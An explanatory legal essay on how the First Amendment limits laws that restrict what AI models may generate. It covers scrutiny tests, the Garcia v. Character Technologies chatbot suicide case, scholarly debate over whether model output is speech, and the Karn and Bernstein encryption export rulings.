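# Constitutional limits on laws that restrict what AI models may generate

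## What does the First Amendment protect, and how do courts test a law against it?

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". The text mentions only Congress, but courts have long applied it to states and cities too. It has become central to AI regulation because legislatures now write laws about what AI models may produce, including fake nude images, imitations of politicians, and chatbot replies that could push a teenager towards suicide. Some proposals would go further and require the most capable models to refuse to help with weapons, or keep such models off the market until a regulator approves them. A company or user who objects to such a law can ask a court to strike it down as an unconstitutional restriction on speech.

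The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. If a developer trains its chatbot to decline questions about explosives, users have no constitutional complaint, because a private firm made that choice. A court can review a statute that orders the developer to do the same thing. Informal pressure from officials can also count as government action. *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, cites a 2024 ruling that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. The Amendment also covers compelled speech, which is speech that a law requires, such as a label or a disclosure.

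### The order in which a court reasons

The American Civil Liberties Union's primer *First Amendment 101* (2026) reduces the enquiry to three questions: whether the government is regulating speech, what kind of speech it is, and on what basis the government is regulating it. The court uses the answers to choose how strict a test to apply, then decides whether the law passes.

"Speech" under the First Amendment includes books, photographs, films and video games, as well as the acts of creating and distributing them. It also includes an editor's choice of what to publish and burning a flag in protest. Whether it includes the output of an AI model is disputed. The First Amendment has little bearing on a law that regulates only conduct that expresses nothing.

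Legislatures therefore have an incentive to describe a speech rule as a conduct rule. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed such an attempt in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, sued, and the lower courts treated her sessions as professional conduct that deserved little protection. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that even a law that mostly regulates conduct gets demanding review when officials apply it to speech alone. Under his opinion, a state may still restrict speech that is bound up with a separate crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive acts for reasons unrelated to their message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires applies even to someone who wants to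 burn a flag.

Chiles was a person talking to her clients, so the justices did not need to decide whether software's output is speech, or whose speech it is. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, went further than the opinion when it concluded that the ruling also stops states from presenting limits on AI recommendations as rules about business conduct.

Once a court finds that a law restricts speech, it asks whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A limit on the size of all billboards is content-neutral, while a limit on political billboards is content-based. Viewpoint discrimination, where the government favours one opinion on a subject over another, is the worst kind of content-based rule, and courts sometimes strike it down without further analysis. Colorado's law discriminated by viewpoint because it let counsellors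 affirm a client's identity but not help the client change it.

Justice Elena Kagan, in a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, added a qualification that could matter for AI. She wrote that a law that restricted speech based on its content but took no side would have raised "a different and more difficult question". A ban on recipes for nerve agents would be such a law, since it singles out a subject without favouring anyone's opinion about it.

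The court then applies one of three main tests.

**Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, such as national security or protecting children, by the least restrictive means. Governments rarely pass this test. California failed it in 2011, when it defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court required the state to identify an actual problem that the ban would solve, and California's evidence fell short.

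**Intermediate scrutiny** applies to most content-neutral laws and to most restrictions on advertising. The law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. New York City met this standard in 1989 with a rule that controlled the volume of concerts at a bandshell in Central Park. The rule was content-neutral because the city wanted to limit noise, regardless of what the musicians sang.

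Under **rational basis review**, a law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Courts ordinarily apply this test to laws that regulate conduct. In a 1986 case, officials used a public health law to close a bookshop where they had found prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment had no bearing on the closure because the law concerned the prostitution, not the sale of books.

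Lawyers in speech cases spend much of their effort arguing over which test applies, because that choice often decides the outcome. Some laws fall between the usual categories. For instance, courts often apply a more lenient test to a rule that makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own product than to other rules on commercial speech.

### Speech that the government may punish

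Some speech falls outside the usual protection. Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) sets out the recognised categories, and courts read nearly all of them narrowly:

- **Incitement** is speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Advocating violence in general remains protected.
- **True threats** are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people. The speaker must at least have ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words that way.
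- **Obscenity** is sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. Much pornography does not qualify.
- **Child sexual abuse material** means visual depictions of sexual conduct by real children. If no real child appears, the material may be protected unless it is obscene. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided the status of altered images of identifiable children.
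- **Defamation** is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. A public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- **Fraud** is a knowing falsehood about something material, meant to mislead a listener who then relies on it or suffers by it.
- **Speech integral to criminal conduct** includes soliciting a crime, conspiring to commit one and offering illegal material.

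"Fighting words", face-to-face insults likely to provoke a blow, are also formally unprotected, but the Supreme Court has not upheld a government action on that basis since 1942. Even within the unprotected categories, officials may not favor some viewpoints over others. In 1992 the Court struck down a city ordinance that punished fighting words only when they insulted people on grounds such as race or religion.

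The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) makes it difficult for legislators to create a new category of unprotected speech for some harmful kind of AI output. Congress had made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. The law mainly targeted "crush videos", in which people torture small animals for a sexual audience. Prosecutors charged Robert Stevens under it for selling dogfight videos, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. The government argued that such depictions should be unprotected because their harm to society outweighed their value as speech.

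Chief Justice John Roberts called that test "startling and dangerous". He wrote that the Constitution had already settled the balance, and that the government could not reopen it whenever some speech seemed not worth protecting. He explained the exception for child abuse material as a case of speech integral to crime, because the market for the images drives the abuse needed to make them. But he left open the possibility that some speech had always lacked protection even though no court had said so. A government that makes this argument needs historical evidence, and in *Chiles* the justices added that it cannot combine several old traditions into a new, broader category.

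A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *United States v. Stevens* (2010), argued that this approach makes it harder for courts to account for social harms as conditions change. The objection has some force for a technology with no history. But under *Stevens*, a legislature can still regulate speech outside the old categories if the law meets the applicable test, and it can still write laws that stay within those categories.

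### How challengers attack a law

A person may bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that a law is invalid in their own circumstances, or a facial challenge, arguing that it is invalid in general. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks and objected only to the ban on talking. A successful facial challenge can stop a law for everyone, but the Supreme Court disfavours such challenges because judges have to guess how officials will use the law.

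Speech cases allow a special kind of facial challenge, called an overbreadth challenge. A court may strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its lawful uses, even if the challenger's own speech is punishable. Courts allow this because other people may keep quiet rather than risk prosecution.

Stevens won on this ground. The statute covered any depiction of an animal being intentionally "wounded" or "killed" if the act was illegal where someone sold the depiction. Hunting is illegal in the District of Columbia, so selling a hunting magazine there could have been a federal crime. Hunting magazines alone had estimated sales of $135 million a year, compared with about $1 million for crush videos. Prosecutors promised to pursue only extreme cruelty, but the justices refused to uphold the law on that basis. They did not decide whether a law limited to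 crush videos would be valid, and Congress passed a narrower statute later the same year.

Overbreadth has since become harder to prove. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court told lower courts to work out everything a law covers and to weigh its unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. The Congressional Research Service notes the awkward result that the challenger generally has to prove overbreadth, while the government has to justify the law under strict or intermediate scrutiny. If an AI statute covered everything from homework helpers to image generators, the two sides could dispute many of its applications.

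Courts can also strike down a law for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by. A duty to prevent "harmful" output, with no definition of harm, would be open to the same challenge.

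Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The historical model is the English licensing system, which required printers to get official permission. A court order can also be a prior restraint, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. But the Court has accepted some licensing, allowing censors to review films in advance if the process had safeguards, including a requirement that the censor promptly go to court to justify a ban.

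In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use this difference to argue that a requirement for government approval before AI models are released would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint with procedural safeguards. They argue that a scheme to classify AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The first claim looks optimistic for any scheme in which approval depends on what a model will say, because the regulator's role would then be closer to a film censor's.

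Most AI rulings so far concern none of these questions in their final form. Lawsuits take years, so challengers usually begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law for a party while the case is decided. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show four things:

1. it is likely to win in the end;
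2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships favours it;
4. the order would serve the public interest.

In speech cases, the challenger's likelihood of winning tends to decide whether a court grants a preliminary injunction, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. But judges often have to predict the outcome before the parties have gathered much evidence. Chiles lost her request for an injunction in December 2022. The Supreme Court reversed more than three years later and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog, which reports on the Court, interpreted the opinion as a strong sign that the ban would fail, but the justices did not apply the test. A federal judge's refusal to suspend a California law on AI training data was also provisional, and it let the state enforce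 the law for the time being.

### Where a law can act on a model

Which of these doctrines matters most depends on what a law regulates, and identifying that requires some idea of how the technology works. A text model generates an answer by calculating how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The weights, run with suitable software, make up the working model. Many image models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's description.

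Developers limit what a model generates in several ways. They can remove dangerous material from the training data. They can train the model further on examples and ratings that reward it for declining certain requests, which builds the tendency to refuse into its weights. They can also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests or outputs and block some of them. Each method misses some harmful material and excludes some harmless material, so a law that requires developers to block harmful output will in practice block some harmless output too. Once someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer, a classifier on the company's server no longer checks it, and further training can weaken its refusals.

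A law can apply at several points between when a model is built and when someone uses it to do harm. *AI meets the gavel*, by the law firm White & Case, describes several recent examples.

| Point of action | What the law controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How developers build a model, or what they disclose about it | California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act makes developers publish summaries of their training data |
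| Release of weights | Whether a developer may publish or export the model itself | No settled AI example; the nearest precedent is the Arms Export Control Act, under which encryption software needed an export licence in the 1990s |
| Model behaviour | What the model may say or must refuse | California's S.B. 243 makes chatbot operators guard against output that could induce suicidal thoughts |
| Offering the tool | Whether a company may supply a product that makes certain material | California's A.B. 621 lets victims of deepfake pornography sue, and reaches businesses that knowingly help services producing it to operate |
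| Sharing the output | Whether someone may publish the result | The federal Take It Down Act prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, real or computer-generated, and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Harmful use | What a person does with the output | The federal wire fraud statute punishes a swindler who uses a cloned voice to obtain money |

Rules on model behaviour or on the tool are capability restrictions, which limit what a model or tool is able or permitted to produce, regardless of what anyone later does with the output. One kind is a refusal mandate, which requires a model to decline certain requests. A distribution rule governs publishing or sharing material once it exists. One statute can combine several of these rules. The approval scheme that Mark and Scher examine would control training, the release of weights and access to models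 through a company's servers.

Lawmakers face a trade-off when they choose between punishing misuse of a model and regulating the model itself. The wire fraud statute applies only to people who commit fraud, so it restricts almost no protected speech. A rule on training or weights affects every later user, including novelists and security researchers. A court that regards their use of the model as speech will ask why the government could not have waited to prosecute the fraud. The government's best answer is that waiting sometimes fails, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, even if the swindler is later prosecuted.

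## Is the output of an AI model speech, and whose speech is it?

One of the first American judges to face this question left it open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, and the makers of the chatbot he had used argued that its words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to rule that they were at that stage of the case. The parties settled before a higher court ruled, so lawyers and scholars still disagree about whether a model's output is speech and, if so, whose.

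### What *Garcia* decided

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He became attached to chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters and had romantic and sexual conversations with them. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app, and later confiscated his phone. In February 2024 he found the phone, exchanged affectionate messages with one of the chatbots and killed himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

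The defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive. They compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011, and to people users meet on social media.

In the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, though a litigant normally cannot assert other people's rights. She relied on a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. She added in a footnote that the chatbot has no rights of its own, citing an appeals court's ruling that a talking cat was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

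She then asked whether the output was speech at all. In her view, speech has to be expressive, and the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model were expressive. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The defendants said a chatbot was like a video game but did not show how.

Judge Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the social media case. Barrett imagined a platform that writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position. The algorithm carries out a human choice, so its removals are expressive. She then imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the tool to determine what that means. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human had made an expressive choice in the second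 example. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of that AI tool.

Judge Conway's order does not bind any other court, and it left open whether AI output is speech, although critics sometimes treat it as a holding that it is not. She refused to dismiss the case on the ground that the output was speech before the parties had gathered evidence, and the company could have raised the argument again. She did not rule on whether the company had its own speech rights, since the defendants had relied only on their users' right to receive the output. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

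The judge's reasoning on speech was brief and relied heavily on questions that Justice Barrett had raised but not answered. FIRE (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, pointed out in a brief that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the constitutional implications "might" differ. But TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had given the judge a reason to wait, urging her not to dismiss such a new kind of case without a factual record.

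Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, under a statute that allows early appeals on contestable legal questions when resolving them could shorten the case. FIRE supported the request, warning that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited a 1997 decision on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. Hundreds of courts later adopted that decision's reasoning.

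*Garcia* produced no such precedent. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

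American courts had not definitively decided whether AI output is speech, or whose speech it is, by July 2026, when Navaroli reviewed the dispute for journalists in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026). The issue has come up again in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject the company's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

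Some rulings bear on the question without deciding it. FIRE cites a 2024 decision that suspended a California law on election deepfakes, and argues that the judge must have regarded AI output as speech. That reads a lot into the decision, because the law restricted people who distributed deepfakes, and those people were plainly communicating. Navaroli describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court reasoned that an algorithm had produced the text and that the text did not express anyone's conviction. American opponents of protecting AI output make a similar argument, although German courts do not apply the First Amendment.

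### The user's right to receive information

The main arguments for protection are based on people's rights and do not require a chatbot to have rights. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson considered the rights of the developers who create the model, the users who read what it writes, and the users who speak with its help. They thought the users' rights probably mattered more than the developers'.

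The argument based on readers' rights has the most Supreme Court precedent behind it. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on cases including *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont objected to having to ask the government for his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his rights as the addressee. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home and said that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas.

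*Stanley* is a weaker precedent for Barthold's argument than *Smith v. California* (1959). He concedes that *Stanley* also rests on privacy in the home, and the Court later refused to extend it to child sexual abuse material. In *Smith*, the Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. It reasoned that if sellers were liable for books they had not read, they would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold uses *Smith* to answer the objection that users have a right only to whatever output remains after the state has regulated developers.

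In each of these cases, though, a human being had made the magazine, film or book. At a panel that NetCaucus (2026) held in Congress, Barthold answered that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights because he died in Greece more than 2,000 years ago. The example shows that people can have a right to read a text even if its source has no constitutional rights. But Aristotle meant what he wrote, so it does not show that a text can be speech when nobody meant anything by it.

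*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that the right to listen depends on there being speech to hear. A walker may find meaning in the shape of a rock in a park, but the city can remove the rock without violating anyone's right to receive its message. The paper makes the same argument about doorbells and smoke detectors, which convey information without speaking. Judge Conway reasoned similarly. She let the company rely on its users' rights, then required it to show that the output was speech.

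Barthold replies that what matters is a text's effect on its reader, whatever its origin. He cites the Supreme Court's 2011 remark that facts are the starting point for much of the speech people need in order to learn and to manage their affairs. His account seems to fit a chatbot better than the rock comparison does. A walker has to supply the rock's meaning, while a chatbot's user receives sentences containing claims that the user can check, accept or dispute.

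### The developer's choices

A developer chooses what text to train a model on, which answers to reward and which requests the model should decline. Barthold compares these decisions to a newspaper editor's. He relies on *Moody*, where a majority of the justices described a platform's curation of its feed as expressive, and on a 1995 case about Boston's St Patrick's Day parade. In the parade case, the Court let the organisers exclude a gay and lesbian group, even though the organisers had admitted many kinds of marchers without editing their messages. Barthold concludes that a company can combine many voices into a single expressive product without vetting each one.

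He also points to Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. That blame is poor evidence that the images were Google's speech, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes. But the episode shows that a developer can tune a model towards a recognisable outlook, whether or not it foresees the results.

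Opponents reply that choosing a model's general tendencies is different from choosing its words. Atkinson and colleagues quote Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said that models are "grown more than they are programmed". They also note that Google tells users not to attribute Gemini's suggestions to the company. A company that disowns its chatbot's statements when they turn out to be false will have trouble arguing in court that the same statements are its own speech when a state tries to restrict them.

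Plaintiffs' own claims can imply that AI output is speech. FIRE observes that Garcia's complaint described the chatbot's messages as the defendants' words, which they "said to Sewell" through their product. FIRE also argues that courts hearing defamation suits against AI companies must be treating the output as speech, because a defendant cannot defame anyone without making a statement.

Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took a middle position at the NetCaucus panel, saying that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive but much of it is not. On that view, a developer's claim is strongest for deliberate policies, such as how readily a model refuses or how firmly it contradicts a user who is wrong, and weakest for a particular sentence the developer neither foresaw nor wanted. Even Atkinson and colleagues accept that output may be speech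 when a developer directs a model to produce something specific, though they reject the idea that a trivial filter makes everything else the model writes speech. The developer of a chatbot tuned to argue for vegetarianism would therefore have a better claim than the developer of a general assistant that happens to recommend a vegetarian meal.

### The user's own speech

People also use models to say things themselves. FIRE gives the example of a candidate who cannot afford campaign staff and drafts leaflets with AI. Barthold compares a model to a video camera, and a restriction on models to a tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The Supreme Court struck down such a tax in 1983.

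FIRE adds that several appeals courts have refused to distinguish between making speech and the finished product. In a 2010 case about tattoo parlours, for instance, one court gave the process of tattooing the same protection as the tattoo. But FIRE acknowledges that in 2022 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave the creation of speech on public land less protection than its communication.

It is hard to tell how much of the output comes from the user. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a prompt only makes the desired answer more likely, and that what the model generates depends on training the user does not control. In *Garcia*, for example, users could write a name and description for their own characters, but according to the complaint those characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

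A person's control over a model's output varies widely between uses. Someone who publishes a model's draft as their own opinion is speaking, just as a politician is when reading a speechwriter's text. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine's side effects has spoken by asking, but it is hard to call the answer that person's speech. To challenge a law that blocks the answer, they would have to rely on their rights as a reader.

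### The case that nobody is speaking

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that the First Amendment does not protect model output because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything when a model produces text. Others reach the same conclusion by proposing a test for speech that model output would fail.

According to Atkinson and colleagues, whether something counts as speech depends on human intention. In 1969 the Supreme Court protected students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor have no such protection because nobody means anything by them. Atkinson and colleagues argue that intention requires sentience and self-awareness, which models lack, and that courts have in any case recognised only human speech. Their argument is about general-purpose models such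 as GPT-4, and they do not rule out that some AI output could qualify.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They compare a model that succeeds at humanlike tasks to a stopped clock that is right twice a day, which describes current models poorly. But their legal argument does not depend on that comparison, since a model could answer every question correctly without intending to communicate.

Barthold replies that courts have never measured intention in this way. His examples are Jackson Pollock, who did not know where each splash of paint would land, and a newspaper editor who might choose an article by tossing a coin. He would ask only whether a human choice contributed to the output, however remotely, and whether the output is expressive. But Pollock looked at each canvas and decided to exhibit it, while no one at a developer reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. Barthold's rule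 would also cover a great deal, since there is some human choice behind every automated message. Atkinson and colleagues' rule covers too little, because it gives no weight to the reader, even when the output is a clear and accurate explanation of how to vote.

In *Speech Certainty* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue for a narrower requirement, that speech is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. A developer learns what a model has generated only afterwards, if at all. Navaroli notes that this requirement would deny protection to the output of every system trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. These systems include spam filters as well as chatbots.

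The bookseller in *Smith* is a partial counterexample, since the Court protected him from liability for books whose contents he did not know. Austin and Levy could answer that each book had an author who did know. Atkinson and colleagues accept the requirement but consider it too weak by itself, because a gorilla that uses sign language may know what it is saying and still has no right to free speech.

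Another proposal would borrow a test from copyright law, which protects a work only if its author is human. The US Copyright Office advised in 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give users enough control to count as authors of the output. Users can still own the parts they wrote, selected or arranged. If courts applied this test to speech, a chatbot's unedited reply would not be protected, but an AI-generated essay that someone had substantially rewritten would be. One practical advantage is that courts and officials already have experience separating human contributions from automated ones.

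Copyright law decides who may own a work and charge for copies, which is a separate question from whether the work is speech. Nobody can copyright a bare fact, yet the Supreme Court treats publishing facts as speech. If a text has no author, that is a reason to let everyone print it, but it does not follow that a state may suppress it.

### A ban on criticising the governor

Suppose a state made it illegal for chatbots to criticise the state's governor. Under a strict version of the argument that nobody is speaking when a chatbot produces text, a court would have no obvious First Amendment reason to strike the law down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that governments could pass laws like this if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, and FIRE makes the same point about criticism of officials.

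The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that a government could not require a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, to answer "yes" when someone asks whether a particular viewpoint is correct. Atkinson and colleagues call the example nonsensical because they cannot see how anyone would rig the toy or enforce the rule. Their objection does not apply to chatbots, because developers already train them to avoid some subjects and to handle others in a particular way.

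Opponents of protection have two better replies. One is that citizens would remain free to write their own attacks on the governor. The other is that a court could look at the law's purpose, because a rule meant to shield the governor from criticism targets public debate, whatever produces the text. This second reply would probably defeat the law, but opponents who make it concede that readers have an interest in what a model writes even if nobody is speaking, which is most of what Barthold wants to establish.

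The theory that defeats the governor's law also poses a difficulty for supporters of protection, because it would let a company raise a First Amendment objection to a law against chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. The objection might fail, because a state can defend a content-based law under strict scrutiny. Kate Ruane, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the NetCaucus panel that the First Amendment has never been absolute, and that the harder question is who should be liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm. Barthold also leaves some room for suits alleging that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, though he would set a high bar for proving it.

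### Why it matters whose speech it is

The governor's law would fail under any of the three theories of protection. It would keep criticism from readers, override the developer's decision about what its model may generate, and stop citizens from using the model to write a protest. Other laws would be vulnerable under one theory but largely safe under another.

| Law | Objection from the user as reader | Objection from the developer | Objection from the user as speaker |
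|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chatbot criticism of the governor | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Order to add the government's view to every answer | Weaker, since readers lose no information | Strong, because the law compels speech | Weak, unless it alters text the user is writing |
| Ban on a model made and run by a foreign company | Strong, as in *Lamont* | Weak | Strong for people who write with the model |
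| Limits on messages between AI agents that no person reads | Weak | Depends on how far the developer shaped the messages | Weak, unless a person is communicating through the agents |

The difference between a developer's rights and a user's is clearest when the model is foreign. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a developer in Beijing could not object to a restriction on its own behalf. An American user could, because in *Lamont* the Court protected a reader of Chinese propaganda without considering its publisher's rights. The user might still lose, since in 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned, even though millions of Americans used it to speak and to watch others.

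AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, weaken the argument based on readers' interests. Ruane asked what the First Amendment would have to do with an agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. The purchase involves words, but nobody reads them to learn or to form an opinion. A court could treat a rule about such purchases as ordinary regulation of conduct.

The choice of theory also affects how a state can defend a refusal mandate. A developer whose model already declines the requests the mandate covers has little basis to object on its own behalf, because the law does not override any choice it wants to make. Its users could still object that the state is keeping information from them, and under Judge Conway's ruling on third-party rights, the developer could raise that objection for them.

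## What did the encryption cases decide about code and export licences?

No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's output is speech, but several have ruled on computer code. Code raises a similar difficulty, because a person can read it to learn a method and a computer can run it to carry the method out. The first cases concerned encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government feared that strong encryption would stop its intelligence agencies from reading the foreign communications they intercepted, so it put encryption software on the United States Munitions List, a catalogue of military goods that nobody may export without a State Department licence.

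### *Karn*: the same code in a book and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. Part of the book is printed source code, the human-readable text of a program. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence.

Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code. The State Department classified the diskette as a "defense article" on the munitions list, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). In an explanation that EFF archived, the department said that each program on the diskette had its own file, which a user could easily compile into instructions that a computer can run.

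Karn sued, arguing that the printed code and the diskette were functionally the same. The government's lawyers conceded that someone could eventually use the printed code to encrypt messages, but said the diskette made this much easier. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey upheld the licence requirement under intermediate scrutiny. He assumed that the code was speech, but found that officials were controlling the diskette because it made encryption easier, not because of any idea it expressed.

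No higher court reviewed that reasoning. The government moved its encryption controls to the U.S. Department of Commerce while Karn's appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent the case back in 1997. Karn then submitted the diskette to the department, which again classified it as controlled encryption software in its reply, *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette*.

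### *Bernstein*: a licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output of fixed size from which nobody can recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around one of the many hash functions already in public use. Snuffle showed how to do this in fewer than four printed pages of source code. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

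Bernstein wanted to publish the source code, a paper about the method, and instructions that restated the code in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. A few months later the department gave up its claim to control the paper, but not the code or the English instructions.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech, the first such ruling according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the State Department's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

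By then President Clinton had transferred control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own licensing rules. Bernstein challenged those too, and Patel struck them down in August 1997. The new rules generally exempted code printed on paper but not code in electronic form. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* quotes her view that this exception "makes little or no sense and is untenable". She barred the government from enforcing the rules against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

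Under the Commerce rules, posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as "exporting" it. Officials assessed whether each proposed export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein on the government's appeal in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion relied on a 1988 Supreme Court case about an ordinance that let a mayor decide who could place newspaper racks on city property. Under that precedent, a person may challenge a licensing scheme without first applying for a licence if the scheme gives officials wide power to suppress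 speech they dislike and is closely enough connected with expression.

The export rules clearly gave officials that power. Fletcher called the national-interest standard "little better than no constraint at all". It was harder to decide whether the rules were closely connected with expression. Bernstein had submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers explaining that source code let them set out a method precisely and let colleagues test it, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. From this evidence, Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations.

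The government replied that source code differs from recipes, blueprints and how-to manuals because it can control a computer without informing anybody. Fletcher answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until someone has compiled it. She also rejected the idea that speech loses all protection if it has any functional element. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to license speech in order to control its effects on machines.

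She then compared the rules with the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of film censors. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. The export rules met neither requirement. A direct and immediate danger to national security might have justified even a prior restraint, but the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle posed one.

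Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces. She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based. She did not need to, because the Supreme Court has said that a licensing scheme that gives officials unlimited discretion is invalid even where the government could lawfully impose a content-neutral ban.

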